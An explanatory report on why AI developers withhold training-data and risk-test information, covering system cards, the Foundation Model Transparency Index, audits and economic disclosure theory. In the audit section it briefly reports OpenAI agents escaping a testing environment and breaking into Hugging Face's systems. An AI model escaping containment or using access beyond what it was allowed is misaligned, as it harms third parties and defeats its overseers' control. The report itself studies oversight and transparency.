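# Why AI developers withhold information about training data and risk testing, and why they resist outside regulation

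## What do AI developers know about their models that outsiders do not?

Large AI models, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, gain their abilities by training on huge collections of text, images and computer code. Only a model's developer, the company or group that trains it, fully knows what is in this training data. Only the developer also has the full results of its pre-deployment risk tests, which check before release whether the model could cause serious harm or behaves dangerously. Developers publish part of this information and withhold the rest, so authors, regulators and customers have to rely on the published part. Legislators in the European Union and California have passed laws requiring developers to publish more, and many developers have fought such laws.

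The gap in knowledge is easiest to see in the history of a single model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and has published two documents about it. *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the model's abilities and risks, and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is a form that EU law requires. OpenAI keeps its internal files private, but a few developers publish theirs. The most useful comparison is *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a model from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that released its training data along with the model.

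### From the first web page to the finished model

A developer first collects training data, partly with a crawler, a program that visits web pages and copies them. It adds datasets that others have compiled, archives it gets through partnerships, conversations with its own users, and synthetic data, which other AI models generate. OpenAI used all of these for Astra. A crawler needs the address of every page it fetches, so a developer can list the sites it copied. The EU form asks for the most relevant domain names, but OpenAI gave kinds of site: technical repositories, legal and government resources, and "region-specific portals". It named one public dataset, Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. It ticked "other", rather than "yes" or "no", when asked whether it had signed commercial licences with rightsholders. It said the crawled data dated from about March 2013, more than two years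 before OpenAI existed, and the only crawler it named was its own, GPTBot.

Developers then filter the data they gathered, removing duplicates, spam, illegal material and much else, so what remains can differ a great deal from the original collection. For its first training stage, the Olmo team published both the pool of 9 trillion tokens it began with (a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one) and the mix of about 6 trillion it trained on, so anyone can compare the two. For Astra, OpenAI lists the sorts of filter it may use, such as keyword rules and classifiers, and says it consulted a US government list of piracy sites as "a signal". It does not say how much any filter removed or name any excluded site.

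In large-scale training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, and each error leads to a small adjustment of its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. The developer decides how much of each source goes in and knows how much computing power the run used. An outsider learns from the EU form that Astra's text came to "more than 10 trillion tokens". That is the form's top band, which has no upper limit, and the band below it runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI also announced it had used more than 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips on which models train, at a site in Texas. The number of chips does not give the total computation, which also depends on how long they ran.

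Refinement, or post-training, then turns a text predictor into a usable assistant, with far less data. For Olmo 3, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 5.93 trillion tokens for the first stage, 150 billion for the specialised stages after it and 45 billion for post-training, which is under 1% of the total. Yet developers do much of their work on a model's conduct at this stage, including what it refuses to do. They write or commission examples, and they use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones. The developer holds both the examples and the scoring rules. The public knows that professionals wrote samples of office work for Astra, and that GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed internal and third-party models generated synthetic data for it. Axios, in *"Welcome to the AGI era,"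 OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), adds that other models had a significant role in supervising Astra's training, a first for an OpenAI model.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic has described its training data only briefly. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, it called the data "a proprietary mix" of public web information, public and private datasets, and synthetic data.

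### Risk tests, system cards and safety frameworks

A developer tests a model for danger before releasing it, and the public learns about this testing through two kinds of document, both written by the developer. A safety framework is a written policy that sets out in advance which risks the developer tests for, what thresholds count as dangerous, and what it will do if a model crosses them. A system card, or model card, is published with a particular model and describes its abilities, risk tests and safeguards, including whether it crossed the framework's thresholds.

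OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes the levels High and Critical. In biology, a High model could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. A Critical model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole process without a human. OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, High for biology and chemistry, and below High for AI self-improvement.

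The biology result shows how much a reader can and cannot check. OpenAI ran four tests of laboratory know-how and compared each score with a mark derived from human experts:

- On 322 virology questions the mark was 31%, and Astra scored 55.78%.
- On 108 questions about faulty lab protocols the mark was 54%, and Astra fell short with 41.36%.
- On sixty multiple-choice questions about hands-on knowledge the mark was 80%. Astra scored 63.33%, but it had declined to answer many of them, and when OpenAI counted every refusal as a success the score rose to 90%.

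OpenAI judged that Astra had passed the mark on three of the four tests and cautiously treated it as High. Outsiders can follow that reasoning, but they can't repeat the sixty-question test because OpenAI and its partner never published the questions. HealthBench, by contrast, is a public set of medical tests. OpenAI misconfigured its HealthBench runs and corrected Astra's scores nineteen days after release. An outsider with access to the model could have rerun HealthBench and noticed the error.

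Developers learn some of what they know by using the model. OpenAI's staff worked with Astra before the public did, under safeguards the framework requires at that level of cyber ability: encrypted copies of the model, an initial period of restricted use, and monitoring that can call in a person to stop the work. OpenAI says it paused work that did not comply, but the card's section on internal use does not include the number of pauses or a start date for any of this. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, also examined Astra, but noted that limited testing time had restricted the depth of its analysis.

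Cards can still contain facts that no user would discover. In its 319-page card of June 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Fable 5 would give weaker help with requests about building frontier models (those among the most capable of their time). The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out the passage on his blog because users would get no notice when the limit applied. Anthropic has since modified the limit, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Cards do not always accompany a public release. In April 2026 Anthropic published one for Claude Mythos Preview, which it had decided not to make generally available.

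Once a model is released, outsiders can examine its behaviour. OpenAI gave Astra first to selected organisations and promised it to paying ChatGPT customers within days. Some developers go further and let anyone download the weights. This helps researchers a good deal, but they can't simply read from the weights which books the model was trained on or which tests the developer ran. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all publish weights, but Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) describes them as "quite opaque".

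### Who wants the information, and for what

Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024), an analysis by a European think tank, describes the different reasons people ask for training data. Authors and publishers want to know whether a developer used their works and respected their requests to opt out. Privacy regulators want to know whether the data includes personal information, since European law gives people rights to see and erase theirs. Researchers who study why models invent facts want to know which subjects the data covers. Anti-discrimination bodies look for skewed or prejudiced sources, and start-ups want to know where to find good data.

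These requests need different levels of detail. A list of websites would help a newspaper but do little for a novelist, who needs to know about individual books. A privacy regulator may care more about how the data was filtered than where it came from.

Risk test results matter to a different set of people. Businesses want to know whether a model is safe to build on, insurers and investors want to know whether its developer is a good risk, and governments want to know whether the model could help someone attack a power grid. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that they can rarely establish from public information the exact conditions of a test, or whether a company softened or withheld a bad result. The public also has an interest in the results, because people bear the consequences of a failure whether or not they use the product.

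### Publishing, confiding and opening the files

"Disclosure" can mean at least three things, and much of the dispute turns on which one a speaker has in mind.

When a developer discloses information publicly, anyone can read it, including authors and researchers who have no official standing, and strangers can spot mistakes. But competitors and attackers can read it too, and the developer cannot take it back.

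Confidential disclosure gives the information to a regulator or auditor who is not allowed to publish it. If it goes to a regulator, rivals learn nothing unless it leaks, but the public has to trust that the agency understands the information and is free to act on it. That trust can be fragile. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which now has a longer name and the initials CAISSI, is the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models by agreement with developers. In November 2026, PBS News carried an Associated Press report, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence.

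In an audit, an outside party checks the developer's claims against a stated standard and examines the evidence directly, which may include the model's internals, training records and interviews with staff. The public sees only the auditor's conclusion and has to trust that the evidence supports it. An audit is the most intrusive arrangement for the developer, and an auditor's employee could later take what they learned to a rival. Audits of training data are also rare. Of the thirteen companies that Stanford HAI and its partners assessed in 2025, only IBM gave outside parties such as auditors access to its training data.

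Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing information is not enough, because many details are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them. They propose giving auditors deep access. The public would get a redacted report, while the company's board and executives and, in some cases, regulators would get the full one. Brundage founded an institute to promote such audits, so he has a stake in the idea, but it is sensible to give these groups different reports.

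What outsiders can learn and report depends on the terms a developer agrees to. In 2026 OpenAI's AI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation, in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report. A developer can thus grant access without granting the right to publish. Reuters, in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), found that OpenAI and Anthropic both sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, weeks after endorsing the evaluators' editorial independence.

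Opposing sides in disputes over disclosure often argue about different things. When the EU was drafting its form for describing training data, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology firms, objected to "publicly sharing the exact content" used in training. Open Future replied that the law asked for a summary of the data, not the data itself. Similarly, a developer that shows its test results to a government agency has met the agency's request, but its customers still haven't seen the results.

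### From the GPT-3 paper to the GPT-4 report

Developers did not always publish so little. When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, printed the recipe:

| Dataset, largest first | Share of training | Size in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, after filtering | 60% | 410 billion |
| Books2 | 8% | 55 billion |
| WebText2 | 22% | 19 billion |
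| Books1 | 8% | 12 billion |
| Wikipedia | 3% | 3 billion |

The share of training is each dataset's sampling weight, which OpenAI did not set in proportion to the dataset's size. WebText2, a collection of web pages, made up about 4% of the available tokens but 22% of the text used in training, because the researchers thought it was of higher quality. Training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but covered less than half of Common Crawl. The researchers also reported that filtering had cut Common Crawl from 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes, and that a bug had left some test questions in the training data, which they did not fix because retraining would have cost too much. But Brown and colleagues described Books1 and Books2 only as "two internet-based books corpora", so an author could not tell from the paper whether a particular book was included.

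Three years later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) no longer explained how the model was made. Its one sentence on the sources of data for the first training stage lists publicly available data, such as internet data, and data licensed from third parties. OpenAI withheld how it built the dataset, along with the model's size, hardware, computing power and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models. A few facts about the data appear in footnotes, including that parts of a well-known benchmark had accidentally ended up in the training set.

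The same report disclosed more about risk than about training data, and came with an extensive system card on dangers such as disinformation and cyberattacks. OpenAI also said it was committed to independent auditing. It had stopped publishing technical details, but planned to share some of them with additional third parties of its choosing, who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. The 2026 Astra card again has a single sentence on the contents of the training data, and by the Stanford group's measure, the industry as a whole disclosed less in 2025 than in 2024.

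## How much do developers disclose, and how is it measured?

The finding that the industry disclosed less in 2025 than in 2024 comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard that researchers at Stanford and other universities have published three times since 2023. "Foundation model" is their term for a large model that can serve many purposes. They score each company's disclosures about its flagship model on 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, with one point for each yes.

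*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition of the index. Thirty-four of its indicators cover what goes into a model, mainly training data and computing power. Thirty cover the model itself, including its risks, and thirty-six cover its use after release. The edition came out in December 2025, and the group had not published another by early December 2026, so the newest scores are for models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which are well behind GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.

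### How a company wins a point

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which runs the index, posts a report on each company with the scoring rules beside the answers. The *IBM Transparency Report* is worth reading closely because IBM scored 95 points, the highest in any edition.

To earn the point for data size, a company must state how much data it trained on, to at least one significant figure, with separate amounts for text, images and other types of data. IBM earned it by stating that it had trained its Granite models on 12 trillion tokens. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, also earned the point, and the other eight companies did not. OpenAI's later statement that Astra's text came to "more than 10 trillion tokens" would probably fail because it gives only a minimum.

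Another data indicator covers payment for licensed data. IBM named four suppliers, said it paid three of them a licence fee, and said its contract with the fourth barred it from discussing terms. It received the point because the rule accepts a contractual ban as an answer. IBM earned five of its twelve points for data acquisition by stating that something did not apply. Three were for human-written training data, which it said it had not acquired, and two were for data from its users, which it said it did not use. It is useful for customers to know that IBM says it doesn't train on their prompts, but a company with simple data sources can get full marks more easily than one that pays large numbers of people to write examples.

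For risk, one indicator requires a developer to test a model's risks before release and publish the results at release. IBM earned the point by publishing seven scores, one for each kind of harm, such as deception or violence. They ranged from 0.81 to 0.87, where higher is better. Anthropic, OpenAI and the Israeli developer AI21 Labs also earned the point. A separate indicator requires the code and prompts that would let an outsider rerun the tests, and only IBM supplied them.

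The team contacted 23 companies in 2025 and asked each to report on all 100 indicators. Seven agreed. The researchers wrote reports on six others themselves, including Anthropic and xAI, using public sources and an AI agent to help search. Ten companies did not take part, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia. One company said its team was too busy, and another said it did not see itself as an AI developer. Two researchers scored every answer independently and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then dispute their scores or add information, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

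### The December 2025 scores

The average was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. In the table below, "data acquisition" covers where the data came from. "Data properties" covers its size, languages and subjects, and whether outsiders can see or rebuild it. The 2023 column shows the six companies scored in all three editions.

| Company | Total, 2023 | Total, 2025 | Data acquisition (of 12) | Data properties (of 5) | Risks (of 5) |
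|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 95 | 12 | 5 | 5 |
| Writer | – | 72 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 66 | 11 | 0 | 3 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 46 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Google | 40 | 41 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Amazon | 12 | 39 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 35 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| DeepSeek | – | 32 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Meta | 54 | 31 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Alibaba | – | 26 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Mistral | – | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Midjourney | – | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
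| xAI | – | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On average, companies earned 31% of the points for data acquisition, 15% for data properties and 32% for risks. OpenAI earned only one of the seventeen points for data but three of the five for risks, an imbalance also found in its GPT-4 report and its Astra card. Total scores can hide such gaps. Fortune (2023) reported that Hugging Face came second in the 2023 edition, with 53 points for its model BLOOMZ, but earned none for risks or for measures against them.

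Among the six companies scored in every edition, the ranking has almost reversed. Meta and OpenAI were first and second in 2023 and are now last and second to last. AI21 Labs has risen from fifth to first and Anthropic from fourth to second, while Google remains third with nearly the same score. But companies have remained secretive about data in all three editions. Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's leaders, told Fortune in 2023 that companies disclosed even less about data and computing power than his team had expected.

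### Did disclosure really fall?

Much of the 17-point drop comes from a change in which companies were scored. DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney joined in 2025 and averaged about 22 points. Some developers from 2024 had left, including that year's top scorer, which had 85 points. The nine companies scored in both years fell from an average of about 55 to 49, a drop of 5 or 6 points, which is roughly a third of the overall drop. Their individual changes varied widely: IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while Mistral lost 37, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14.

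The researchers also changed the questions, writing 55 new indicators, altering 36 and keeping only 9 unchanged. Some are now harder to satisfy. A company could once earn a point with an incomplete description of its model's abilities, but it must now list the abilities it specifically trained for during post-training. Others are easier, since a company has to name only its five largest data sources of each kind and can sometimes earn a point by explaining that another party holds the information. Wan and colleagues mention the new questions as one possible cause of the decline but do not estimate the size of their effect.

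Scores also depend heavily on how the team gathers information. In 2023 the researchers looked for what companies had already published. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) they kept the same 100 indicators but asked companies to submit reports, and each company disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. This accounts for much of the rise in the average score from 37 to 58. Participation then fell from 74% of the companies contacted to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Mistral and Anthropic wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Not reporting probably lowers a company's score, because companies that wrote their own 2025 reports averaged 54 points and those that left it to the team averaged 25, though companies that decline to report may also be more secretive in general. The public loses information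 when a company stops reporting, but the documents the company publishes with its models may be no worse than before.

Some companies, though, stopped disclosing information they used to give. AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that it had trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, but gave no figure in 2025. The scoring rule hardly changed. Stanford CRFM's *IBM* records that companies already had to give the size to one significant figure in 2024. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and no list of prohibited behaviours like the one it had given for Llama 2. Mistral's score fell partly because the team assessed a downloadable model in 2024 and a closed one in 2025.

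Disclosure declined, most clearly at Meta and OpenAI. But the 17-point drop greatly overstates the change at a typical company, and the new questions alone could account for the remaining 5 or 6 points.

### What a point is worth

Publishing a document is not enough for a company to score well. Google, OpenAI and Amazon received none of the four points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. Wan and colleagues found that model cards and technical reports generally omit this information.

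A specific answer can still be of little use. IBM stated that 40% of the data it acquired concerned finance and business, which helps a researcher but not a novelist who wants to know whether the data includes a particular book. IBM also earned the point for describing its data well enough for outsiders to replicate it, although they could not rebuild the whole collection from its list. The rule requires a list of public datasets and of data available from third parties, but exempts data a company made in-house, and some of IBM's own datasets are not public. Each point also has the same weight. All thirteen companies earned points for publishing terms of use, a log of model changes and a list of prohibited uses, and these points make up a good part of a score of 14.

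The index records whether a developer published its tests but not how good they were, a weakness that matters most for risk. IBM's seven numbers and OpenAI's system card for o3 earned the same point for risk evaluation, though a score on harmful answers doesn't measure whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

### Grades for the risk tests themselves

The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) offers such a judgement and is much more recent. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff gathered evidence on nine companies from public documents and a survey, which five of them answered. Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades in six areas, covering 37 indicators.

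| Company | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | D- | D |
| Z.ai | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | D- |

The risk grade covers whether a company tests for dangerous abilities, how hard it tries to bring them out, and what access it gives outsiders. The experts found that no company had run a human uplift trial on the model they assessed. In such a trial, researchers compare what people can do with and without the model's help. Almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its tests.

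These grades are harder to trace than Stanford's points. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential. Besides disclosure, the information-sharing grade reflects a company's stance on safety laws, whether it answered the institute's survey, and whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. A company that publishes a great deal could therefore still lose marks for its political positions. One of the seven experts, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation.

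The institute concedes that it cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume official reports are truthful. It also struggles to distinguish a company that does little from one that does more but doesn't disclose it, and a company may get an F for risk assessment for either reason. Outsiders deciding whether to trust a company have the same problem.

### Which companies disclose most

Wan and colleagues also compared types of company. Because the sample includes only thirteen companies, IBM's score of 95 can raise a whole group's average, so the averages are worth calculating without it.

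| Group, with number of companies | Average score | Average without IBM |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes the flagship model's weights (5) | 50 | 39 |
| Keeps the weights closed (8) | 35 | 35 |
| Sells mainly to businesses (4) | 68 | 59 |
| Serves consumers, alone or alongside businesses (9) | 29 | 29 |
| Signed the EU code, at least in part (8) | 45 | 38 |
| Did not sign (5) | 34 | 34 |

Only the gap for companies with business customers stays large. Wan and colleagues suggest that a firm building on a model takes on some of its risks, so it wants assurances about data and testing that an ordinary chatbot user would hardly know how to use. In IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI*, researcher Heiko Ludwig said the company had always pitched its models to customers by showing how it made them. But Amazon, also in the business group, scored 39. One of the companies that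 declined to take part argued that this sort of transparency was not appropriate for firms with business customers. The gap might be smaller if it and others like it had taken part.

Developers can publish a model's weights and still disclose little else about it. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, the best-known companies that publish weights, scored about 30 on average, lower than the closed developers. More recently, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

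The EU code of practice is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Developers that signed it scored higher, but the code cannot explain this because it came out partway through the scoring. Wan and colleagues, including Bommasani, who helped write the code, think it had little effect on the 2025 results. They expect the Act's compulsory summaries of training data to raise scores in later editions.

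The largest American developers, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, scored in the middle of the range, between 31 and 46. Anthropic and OpenAI received the same mark on 85 of the 100 indicators. All five companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that it coordinates what its members disclose. They propose that big companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low rank but gain little from a very high one. This is a conjecture, but it fits the pattern of scores. The five do considerably worse than the other companies on data and computing power, and slightly better on matters such as usage policies, which they have the staff to write and which reveal little about how they built their models.

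## Why does competition not force companies to disclose?

A developer with good test results and clean training data has a reason to publish the evidence, because customers might then prefer its models. Customers may also wonder why other developers published nothing. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom formalized this argument, now known as unravelling, and showed that under certain conditions no seller can gain by withholding information. AI developers withhold a great deal, so some of those conditions must not hold for them.

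### Apples in a box

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the idea with a seller of boxed apples. Buyers can tell from the size of the box that it holds at most 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. The seller can be vague or silent but cannot lie. Suppose the label says "at least six". If the box held more, the seller could have said so and charged more, so buyers conclude that it holds exactly six. By the same reasoning, they conclude that a box with no label is empty. The seller foresees this and prints the true number.

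When there are many sellers, the best ones disclose first. For example, firms' quality might range evenly from 0 to 100, with buyers paying a price equal to the quality they expect. If every firm is silent, buyers pay each of them 50, so any firm above 50 does better by disclosing. The firms still silent now average 25, so those between 25 and 50 disclose too. The average drops to 12.5, and this continues until only the worst firm is left, which has nothing to gain by disclosing. In *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of teaching slides from Stanford, Smith takes students through these steps using their own grade averages.

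Grossman's more surprising finding was that the argument doesn't need competition. It works even for a monopolist who will never see the customer again, because the pressure to disclose comes from the buyer's suspicion. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal any of several facts about a product but can't misreport them. The buyer assumes that anything missing is bad, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", so the salesman's best reply is to reveal everything.

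This argument depends on several assumptions. The seller must know the quality, and buyers must know that the seller knows. Disclosure must cost nothing. Buyers must understand what the seller tells them, and be able either to check it or to rely on a law against lying. They must also notice what is missing. Milgrom concedes that his buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which few real buyers can do. Finally, buyers must care about the quality being disclosed. Grossman ranks qualities by what a consumer would pay for them, and if two would fetch the same price, it makes no difference to the consumer which one the product has.

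Where the conditions hold, Grossman saw no need for a law that compels disclosure. He thought a broad law could do harm, because sellers who fear lawsuits would bury the important facts under irrelevant ones. But he warned that his theorem fails when disclosure is costly, and told readers to treat the policy conclusion "with extreme caution".

### When disclosure has a price

In 1983, the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia worked out what happens when disclosure has a cost, which can come from producing and verifying the information or from losing business to rivals who learn from it.

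If disclosure costs c for the same firms, with quality from 0 to 100, a firm of quality x that discloses earns x − c. If it and every firm below it stay silent, buyers pay the group's average quality, x/2. The firm at the margin earns the same either way, so x − c = x/2, which gives x = 2c, and every firm with quality below 2c stays silent.

| Cost of disclosing | Which firms stay silent | What buyers pay a silent firm |
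|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | – |
| 10 | Those below 20 | 10 |
| 30 | Those below 60 | 30 |
| 50 or more | All | 50 |

When disclosure costs 10, some firms worth more than 10 also stay silent. A firm of quality 18 would be left with 8 after publishing, but it gets 10 by staying silent, because buyers can't tell it apart from worse firms. As the cost rises, silence also becomes weaker evidence of poor quality. At a cost of 30, a silent firm could be anything from terrible to fairly good, and a buyer who assumed the worst would usually be wrong. At a cost of 50, even a firm of quality 95 stays silent, because publishing would leave it with only 45.

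*Discretionary Disclosure* (Richardson, 2001) summarises a later result of Verrecchia's, that more firms disclose when their information is more precise, because withholding it then hurts them more. Vague measures of quality therefore make it easier for firms to withhold information.

Smith adds that disclosure in this model moves money from bad firms to good ones without raising the average price, so the firms as a group lose what they spend on it. When disclosure costs 10, the average firm ends up with 42, compared with 50 if nobody disclosed. A firm that did not yet know its own quality would therefore want to commit to never disclosing.

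### Passing for untested

Firms also withhold information that would cost them little to release, which Dye (1985) set out to explain in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*. In the model that grew out of this work, some firms have nothing to report but cannot prove it, so a firm with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one of them.

Suppose there are 200 firms, and half have tested their products. The scores of the 100 tested firms range evenly from 0 to 100. The other 100 firms have run no test, and the quality of their products also averages 50. Buyers can see who publishes a score but not who has one. Call T the score below which a tested firm keeps quiet. About T firms will do so, and their average score will be T/2. The average quality of all the silent firms, tested and untested, is then

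(100 × 50 + T × T/2) ÷ (100 + T)

and this is what buyers pay a silent firm. A tested firm exactly at the cut-off does equally well by publishing or hiding, so its score T must equal that average. Multiplying out gives T² + 200T − 10,000 = 0, and the positive solution is about 41.4.

A firm that scored 5 can therefore keep quiet and sell at 41. Buyers in this model know that about 41 of the 141 silent firms are hiding a poor score, but they can't tell which ones, so they mark down the whole group. The untested firms lose money as a result, since their products are worth 50 on average and sell for 41. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a similar problem, in which every seller runs a test but the test is occasionally inconclusive. A seller with a bad result says nothing and lets the buyer think the test was inconclusive.

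Being able to hide bad scores also weakens a firm's incentive to test. An untested firm gets a price of 41.4. If it runs a test, it can publish a good score and hide a bad one, which raises its average price to 58.6, a gain of about 17. If buyers treated silence as a zero, testing would raise the firm's expected price from 0 to 50. A test that costs 20 would therefore pay for itself only if buyers treated silence as a zero.

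A firm gains more from testing when more of the other firms test. If nine firms in ten test, the same method gives a cut-off of about 24 and a gain of 29 from testing. If only one in ten tests, the cut-off is about 49 and the gain is 13. An industry that starts with little testing may therefore stay that way. If buyers could see which firms had run a test, hiding a bad score would stop working, and the apple seller's logic would apply again.

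### Restaurants and a laboratory game

Restaurant hygiene is a good place to look for unravelling because inspectors already measure it. Los Angeles County had long inspected its restaurants. In November 1997, a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, and within a month the county voted to make restaurants display a grade card in the window. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) followed 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. A restaurant's hygiene score did not affect its revenue before the cards were introduced, but afterwards an A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B.

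Some cities in the county were slow to adopt the rule, so restaurants there received the official card but could choose whether to show it. Their hygiene scores rose almost as much as those of restaurants that had to display the card. Grossman and Milgrom would predict roughly this result once a trusted, standard format exists. But Jin and Leslie caution that the restaurants may have expected display to become compulsory soon, and most of the cities did adopt the rule within a year.

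Maricopa County, Arizona, which introduced voluntary restaurant grades in 2011, is a less encouraging case. Bederson, Jin and colleagues found in *Incomplete Disclosure* that only 58% of subsequent inspections led to an online posting. Restaurants with worse results generally posted less often, but among those with an A, the better ones posted less than the weaker ones. The researchers' preferred explanation is partly "countersignalling", in which the best restaurants stay silent to show confidence. If both the best and the worst restaurants stay silent, customers have no good reason to assume that a silent restaurant is bad. A famous AI developer might benefit from the same ambiguity, though the restaurant data can't establish that.

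Researchers disagree about whether the Los Angeles cards made food safer. Jin and Leslie reported that inspection scores rose by about 5% and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) reanalysed the hospital data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* and concluded that the fall could not be attributed to the cards. A large salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California in the years before the cards were introduced, and they found the same drop in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion but acknowledged that the decline was insignificant when they compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California.

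That concession weakens both the health claim and the claim that kitchens became cleaner. Jin and Leslie had used the hospital figures to argue that scores did not rise merely because inspectors became more generous once their grades affected business. Without those figures, generosity could explain part of the rise. The finding about revenue does not depend on hospital data, and it is more useful here because it shows that customers acted on hygiene information when it was posted as a letter grade in the window.

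In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested in the laboratory whether people treat silence as bad news. In a simple game, one player held private information and chose whether to reveal it to another. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the other players were not suspicious enough of silence, at least until they had received repeated feedback. The informed players predicted these reactions fairly accurately, and those who withheld more did so in line with their predictions. Customers choosing an AI model get little of that feedback, since they may never learn what the developer left out.

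### What is different about AI models

Grossman's own examples show that the theory has problems with technical products. A doctor can easily say "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", but a patient cannot check the claim, and explaining it properly might take four years of medical school. Many readers of a system card are in the patient's position. They could take GPT-6 Astra's high virology score as proof that the model is capable or that it is dangerous. Dutta and Trueman (2002) modelled managers who can prove facts but not what the facts imply. Such managers can't be sure how investors will interpret a disclosure, which affects what they choose to disclose.

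More detail does not necessarily solve this. *Strategic complexity in disclosure* models a manager who can make a disclosure more informative only by making it more complex, and then only sophisticated investors understand it. Anthropic's 319-page system card surely has the same problem. Short documents have a different one. Milgrom shows that if a buyer can absorb only a few facts, the seller will report the most favourable ones. A shrewd buyer can infer that the unreported facts are no better than the weakest reported one, but not how much worse they are. Readers of a launch announcement with a handful of benchmark scores are in about the same position.

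Buyers may also not know what to ask. Grossman admits in a footnote that disclosure laws seem most useful when a product has so many possible defects that buyers don't know which ones to ask about. For example, few customers would have thought to ask Anthropic whether Fable 5 gave weaker help to people building frontier models.

A more serious problem, which better-informed customers would not solve, is that much of the harm from an AI model could fall on other people. A retailer that wants a chatbot for its website has little reason to pay extra for a model that is less able to help someone attack a power grid. A novelist whose book is in the training data may not be a customer. Unravelling reveals only information that changes what buyers will pay, so dangerous capabilities and the contents of training data could stay hidden even if buyers were perfectly sceptical. Warranties, which Grossman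 recommends where quality is hard to verify, have the same limit. A developer could promise to compensate its customers if a model fails, and they would then worry less about its test results, but the promise would not cover anyone else the model harmed.

AI also has no equivalent of the county inspector. In Los Angeles, one agency graded every restaurant on the same scale and issued the same kind of card, while AI developers largely choose their own risk tests and decide how to present them. When no particular test is standard, a missing result proves little, because a developer that withholds a result can look the same as one that never ran the test, as in the example with 200 firms. The Future of Life Institute ran into this problem when it graded companies' risk tests.

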